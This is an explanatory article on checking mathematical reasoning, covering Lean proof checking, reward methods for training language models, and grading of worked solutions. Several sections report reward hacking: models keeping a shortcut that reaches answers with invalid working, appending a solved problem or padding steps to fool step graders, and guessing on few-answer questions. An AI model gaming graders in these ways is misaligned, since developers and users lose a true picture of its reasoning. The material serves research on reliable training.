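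A theorem stated in Lean may not be the one its writer intended. Lean's division for whole numbers drops the remainder, so 13/32 and 1/2 both come out as 0. If the translation into Lean doesn't specify fractions, Lean will accept a proof that 13/32 = 1/2.

The formal proof can also differ from the written argument. Suppose a pupil strikes out the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4, and a language model correctly translates the result into a formal statement about fractions. Lean can confirm by calculation that 16/64 = 1/4 without checking the invalid cancellation.

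In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to translate students' written proofs into Lean and give them feedback. They were particularly concerned that if the system silently repaired a flawed argument, students couldn't tell whether their own reasoning worked. The system therefore shows students, in ordinary language, how it has interpreted each step. This helps students catch some mistranslations, but language models produce the descriptions as well as the translations, so the descriptions may also be wrong.

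When a formal check fails, the written argument may still be sound. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) notes that the failure could come from an error in the argument, a wrong translation, or a proof-search program that isn't good enough. The team broke textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises into 26,116 small steps. An automatic solver and an AI agent, using a simple checker the team built, together proved only 29.6% of the steps, although the team has a Lean proof of every one.

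A checked proof also doesn't have to explain why its result is true. Checking the Jacobian counterexample in Isabelle, another proof checker, left no reasonable doubt that the conjecture is false, but Tao still had to work out why such a map exists.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Cost | Faults it can detect | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Hours of a researcher's time | Faulty rules, and reasons that don't explain the answer | Influences the person never noticed |
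| Question about the answer and the reason | Slow to write, quick to mark | Misconceptions on the list | Unlisted misconceptions, and reasons chosen to fit the answer |
| Question with carefully chosen numbers | Very little, once the faulty rule is known | The rule it was designed to expose | Other faulty rules |
| Expert labels for each step | Close reading by a specialist | False claims and invalid steps | Reasons that the solution leaves out |
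| Program that checks calculations | Expert time to write the problems, then very little | Wrong arithmetic | Misstated rules |
| AI grader | $0.0016 to $0.162 per proof in Grayzel's tests | Many false or missing steps | Gaps that the grader fills in itself |
| Proof checker | Translation into a formal language | Any invalid step in the formal proof | Flaws in the written argument that the translation removes |

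The last four methods judge only the written argument, so they would all accept a good argument for a copied answer. To detect the copying, researchers need other tests, such as adding a hint to the question. It is harder to test whether a sound argument shows why its conclusion is true. An interviewer can ask about this directly, but a proof checker can't assess it, and ProofRank doesn't measure it.

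## What models learn when answers or steps are rewarded

Developers also train language models using checks on answers and reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The scoring method therefore affects how the model reasons as well as how often it is right.

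### Two scores for one solution

Suppose a model has to add the shopper's three prices, £4, £7 and £9, and writes:

4 + 7 = 12

12 + 9 = 20

Both sums are wrong, but the errors cancel, so the final answer of £20 is correct. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so it gives this solution full credit. A process reward depends on the quality of the steps, and a grader who marked each sum would give the solution no credit.

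Training usually compares attempts at the same question. In the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each attempt has an "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If 4 of 16 attempts reach £20 and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, each of the four has an advantage of about 1.7, and each of the others about −0.6. Training therefore reinforces the attempt whose errors cancelled as much as the three that added correctly.

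### How a shortcut can take over

Faulty addition seldom gives the right total, so rewarding one lucky attempt does little harm. A shortcut that works every time on the training questions is more dangerous. A model might, for example, remember an answer and write working that doesn't lead to it.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome reward still favours sound reasoning on average. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that such an attempt gets the right answer, β the same chance for a flawed attempt, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. The average advantages are then:

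sound attempts: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

flawed attempts: −p(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative, so sound reasoning becomes more common. Wen and colleagues accept that this can fail when a model has a bias that happens to produce correct answers.

Flawed attempts can have a low average success rate even when they include a very successful shortcut. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts are sound and reach the right answer 90% of the time. Another 10% use a shortcut that is always right, and the remaining 80% are flawed in other ways and right 5% of the time. Flawed attempts as a group are right only about 16% of the time, so α is well above β. Now suppose each round of training keeps only the attempts with correct answers, and the model learns to reproduce that mixture.

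| Rounds of training | Sound | Shortcut | Other flawed attempts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 23% |
| 1 | 39% | 43% | 17% | 80% |
| 2 | 44% | 55% | 1% | 95% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% | 0% | 97% |
| 20 | 11% | 89% | 0% | 99% |

For two rounds, sound reasoning becomes more common, because both it and the shortcut replace attempts that usually fail. After that, the shortcut starts to replace sound reasoning, because the shortcut is slightly more reliable. Accuracy rises throughout, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not notice the change until the model was given questions on which the shortcut failed.

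A model can earn reward by guessing when a question has few possible answers. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) reports that models exploited such loopholes, and that the gap between their accuracy on training questions and on test questions grew.

### Reasoning errors behind correct answers

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on school word problems. For one version of their model, they repeatedly generated solutions, kept those with correct answers and trained the model on them, much as in the invented example. They trained another version to imitate solutions written by people. They also trained reward models, which score solutions, and used them to choose among 96 attempts at each problem.

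| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a false step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only, reward model chooses | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions, reward model chooses | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two kinds of training produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but models trained on final answers more often reached correct answers through false steps. The error rates for steps are rough. The rates in the first two rows fall to 7.9% and 4.8% if we count only errors that both raters saw, and rise to 31.7% and 18.0% if we count errors that either rater saw. Some of the errors were mild. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day, and the model correctly found that he uses 12 in two days, but wrote that there are "2 days in a day".

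The reward model in the last two rows was trained only on whether final answers were correct. But its predictions about steps matched human step labels 85% of the time, and the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model could recognise a correct step more easily than it could work out the answer. They warn that training on final answers may not produce this agreement with human step labels in subjects where bad steps often lead to good results.

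For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to harder mathematics problems, many more steps than in the earlier work. They trained a reward model on these labels to estimate the chance that each step was correct, and multiplied the chances to score the whole solution. If the model gave the two sums in the shopping example chances of 5% and 10%, the solution would score 0.5%.

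This reward model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems when choosing among as many as 1,860 attempts per problem. On 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 attempts each, it picked a correct answer for 72.9%. A reward model trained on final answers did so for 63.8%, and taking the most common answer gave a correct answer for 61.3%.

Lightman and colleagues used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. They judged the chosen solutions by whether the final answers were correct. Their results therefore show that step labels help to find correct answers, but not that rewarding steps makes a model reason better.

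### The success of rewarding answers

Two years later, DeepSeek used outcome reward to train a model called R1-Zero. It rewarded correct answers and a simple format that separated the reasoning from the answer. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek's researchers had also tried process rewards, and gave three reasons for dropping them. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, the correctness of a step is hard to judge, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a model in training learns to exploit the grader, and retraining the grader takes more computing power. The researchers did find step graders good at ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs.

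The researchers also suspected that human reasoning might not be the best model to copy. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. When the team rewarded a later model for keeping to one language, its performance fell slightly. Reasoning that people find hard to read may still be sound, and for some purposes nobody needs to read it. For example, Uesato and colleagues note that engineers can judge a computer chip layout by its power use and area without understanding how a program found it. They recommend outcome feedback where the result can be tested reliably and completely, and process feedback elsewhere.

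There is some evidence that rewarding correct answers also improves reasoning. Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after such training. When they counted only correct answers, the original model caught up with the trained one if both had enough attempts. When they also required correct reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for every number of attempts up to 1,024, but it showed no such gain on a set with many physics problems. In the team's own training run, the model eventually answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those correct solutions still had flawed reasoning. An eight-billion-parameter AI judge assessed the reasoning, and the team checked only some of its assessments by hand.

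Later results are less encouraging. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how verifiable models' reasoning was and how much it affected their answers. Both improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On tasks where both stayed low, training without written reasoning raised accuracy about as much as training with it. Training first on a few good worked solutions helped considerably.

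*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) identified problems on which the reasoning behind correct answers stayed poor throughout training. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) found that outcome reward raised accuracy on questions about images but made the reasoning less reliable. A step grader helped little, but rewarding answers by their rank within a group improved both accuracy and the reliability of the reasoning.

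### Marking against a rubric

Mang and colleagues, who sorted flawed solutions into six types, tried to remove those flaws through training, using a marking guide, or rubric, for each problem. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write rubrics that would accept any valid method but penalise the six types. The sample rubric in their prompt, for a proof that four points form a square, gives one point for stating what must be proved, six for establishing the necessary properties, and three for drawing the conclusion. A proof that only shows four equal sides loses marks, because the shape could be a rhombus.

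Next, Gemini used the guides to score a range of solutions from 0 to 10, and the team trained a small model to predict these scores from the problem, the guide and the solution. Finally, they trained two copies of a four-billion-parameter model on about 9,000 problems. The reward for one copy was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the reward for the other was its rubric score.

On the 2024 AIME, the model trained on answers produced at least one verified solution within 1,024 attempts for 26.7% of the problems, compared with 62.6% for the model trained on rubrics. When only the final answer had to be correct, the figures were about 58% and 84%, so the rubrics also helped the model find more correct answers.

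| Fault in a solution with a correct answer | Trained on answers | Trained on rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained jump to the right result | 175 | 50 |
| Unchecked condition, such as dividing by x when it might be 0 | 232 | 113 |
| Unproved assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Unexplained jumps fell by 71%. Harmless errors became more common, which the team attributes to longer solutions with more places to slip.

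Gemini verified the solutions, but it had also written the guides and supplied the scores for training the grader, so the rubric-trained model might have learned what Gemini accepts. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with human ones and found good agreement and no bias towards the rubric-trained model. However, a problem counts as solved if any of 1,024 attempts passes, which makes a small error rate in the verifier matter more. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer by flawed reasoning in 50 attempts, and the verifier wrongly passes 5% of such solutions. If its mistakes are independent, it has a 92% chance of passing at least one of the 50.

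The small grader was imperfect too, since 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were flawed. The team can't say how much of the improvement came from the rubrics rather than from having a strong model as a teacher. Its main results are for a small model, so they don't show how much rubrics would help a leading one.

### Explanations written from the answer

Questions with known answers are much easier to collect than good worked solutions, so developers often give a model both the question and the answer, ask it to explain why the answer is correct, and train on the explanation. In a related method, they let the model answer by itself and keep the explanations that led to correct answers. The assumption behind this, which *Self-Training Meets Consistency* (2024) attributes to Zelikman and colleagues, is that explanations leading to correct answers are better than those that don't.

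Explanations that accompany right answers may be better than those that accompany wrong ones and still be bad. *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2024) tested Llama-2 7B on yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The model answered correctly in 59% of its solutions, but GPT-4 judged the explanation valid in only 19% of those. So about 11% of all the solutions had both a right answer and an explanation judged valid. The other 89% reached the right answer a little over half the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

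Training on such explanations also affected graders. Kawabata and Sugawara gave a grader five solutions, only one of which had both a correct answer and a valid explanation. A grader trained on solutions with correct answers chose the valid one 30.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. They then had Llama compare explanations in pairs and trained a grader on the winners, and this grader chose the valid solution 39.0% of the time. But too many rounds of comparison seemed to favour longer explanations.

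Llama-2 is an old model, but newer work has found similar problems. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?*, a paper for a leading 2026 machine learning conference, tested explanations that models wrote after seeing the correct answer. Each question required several facts, and annotators had already recorded the reasoning that connects them. The models' explanations often did not match this reasoning, even on questions the models could answer unaided. They commonly left out key facts, followed a faulty line of reasoning or added irrelevant steps. Giving the models the evidence helped substantially on one of the two sets of questions but less consistently on the other. Some mismatched explanations could be valid alternatives, but an explanation that omits a necessary fact is incomplete.

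In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving four newer models the answer helps them find faulty steps. The answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons and had a negligible effect in the other. When the models wrote their own reasoning, having the answer consistently improved their scores on only one of four question sets, and only slightly.

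An explanation written from a known answer can't show how the model found that answer, but it can still be sound and teach a good method. Textbook authors also usually know the answer before they write the solution.

### How models exploit step graders

Models can also learn to raise their scores without reasoning better when steps are rewarded. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes three ways this happened during training. Some models failed to solve the problem, then added a different, already solved problem and received full marks for it. Others wrote more and more steps, or put everything into one step, depending on how the reward combined the step scores.

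A reward based on step scores can depend on how many steps a solution has. If the reward is the average step score, a solution with one true step and one false one gets 0.5, but adding eight trivial true steps raises this to 0.9. Multiplying the chances that each step is correct favors fewer steps instead. Ten steps with a 95% chance each score about 60%, while a single vague step with a 90% chance scores 90%. The graders that Sun and colleagues tested also did not penalize missing steps when the answer was correct, so training against such graders could teach a model to leave out the hard parts.

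A program can be harder to exploit than a trained grader. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes checking each step, without step labels, against rules about what kind of input and output it should have. But a rule that only requires a sum to produce a number would accept 4 + 7 = 12.

Researchers have also looked for cheaper ways to train graders. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a grader reasons about a solution and then predicts whether its outcome is correct. The grader is rewarded only for the prediction, but it also gets better at judging steps, because a bad step usually means a wrong answer. This reward is misleading in the shopping example, where the answer is correct despite two errors. A grader that noticed both errors and predicted that the answer was wrong would not be rewarded.

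### Models that check their own proofs

Rewarding correct final answers doesn't help with proofs, because the problem often states the result and the task is to justify it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to grade proofs as well as write them. Mathematicians first scored a set of proofs, giving 1 to complete proofs, 0.5 to those with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to those with fatal flaws. The grader had to list a proof's faults and predict its score, and it received more reward the closer its prediction was to the mathematicians' score.

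This left a loophole, because a grader could predict the right score for a bad proof but invent the faults it reported. The team closed it by adding a second grader, which checked whether the faults were real and whether they justified the score. The average quality of the first grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the second grader gave those ratings.

The model that wrote proofs also had to assess them. Its proof counted for 76% of the reward and its assessment for 24%. A model that wrote a worthless proof and called it perfect earned nothing, but one that accurately described the faults could earn 0.24. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earned 1. The model therefore earned the most by finding and fixing faults before it finished.

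The model used a large amount of computing power. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs and 64 reviews of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts, rather than the model itself, marked these proofs.

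The same model wrote and reviewed the proofs, so an error it tends to miss could in principle pass all 64 reviews. In the competitions, every problem that the experts judged fully solved had a proof that passed all 64, and on the others the model usually found real faults in its own attempts. In the last two rounds of training, the team replaced all human labels with labels from repeated automatic reviews. The team reports that these labels agreed well with expert judgement, but harder proofs will be harder for experts to check.
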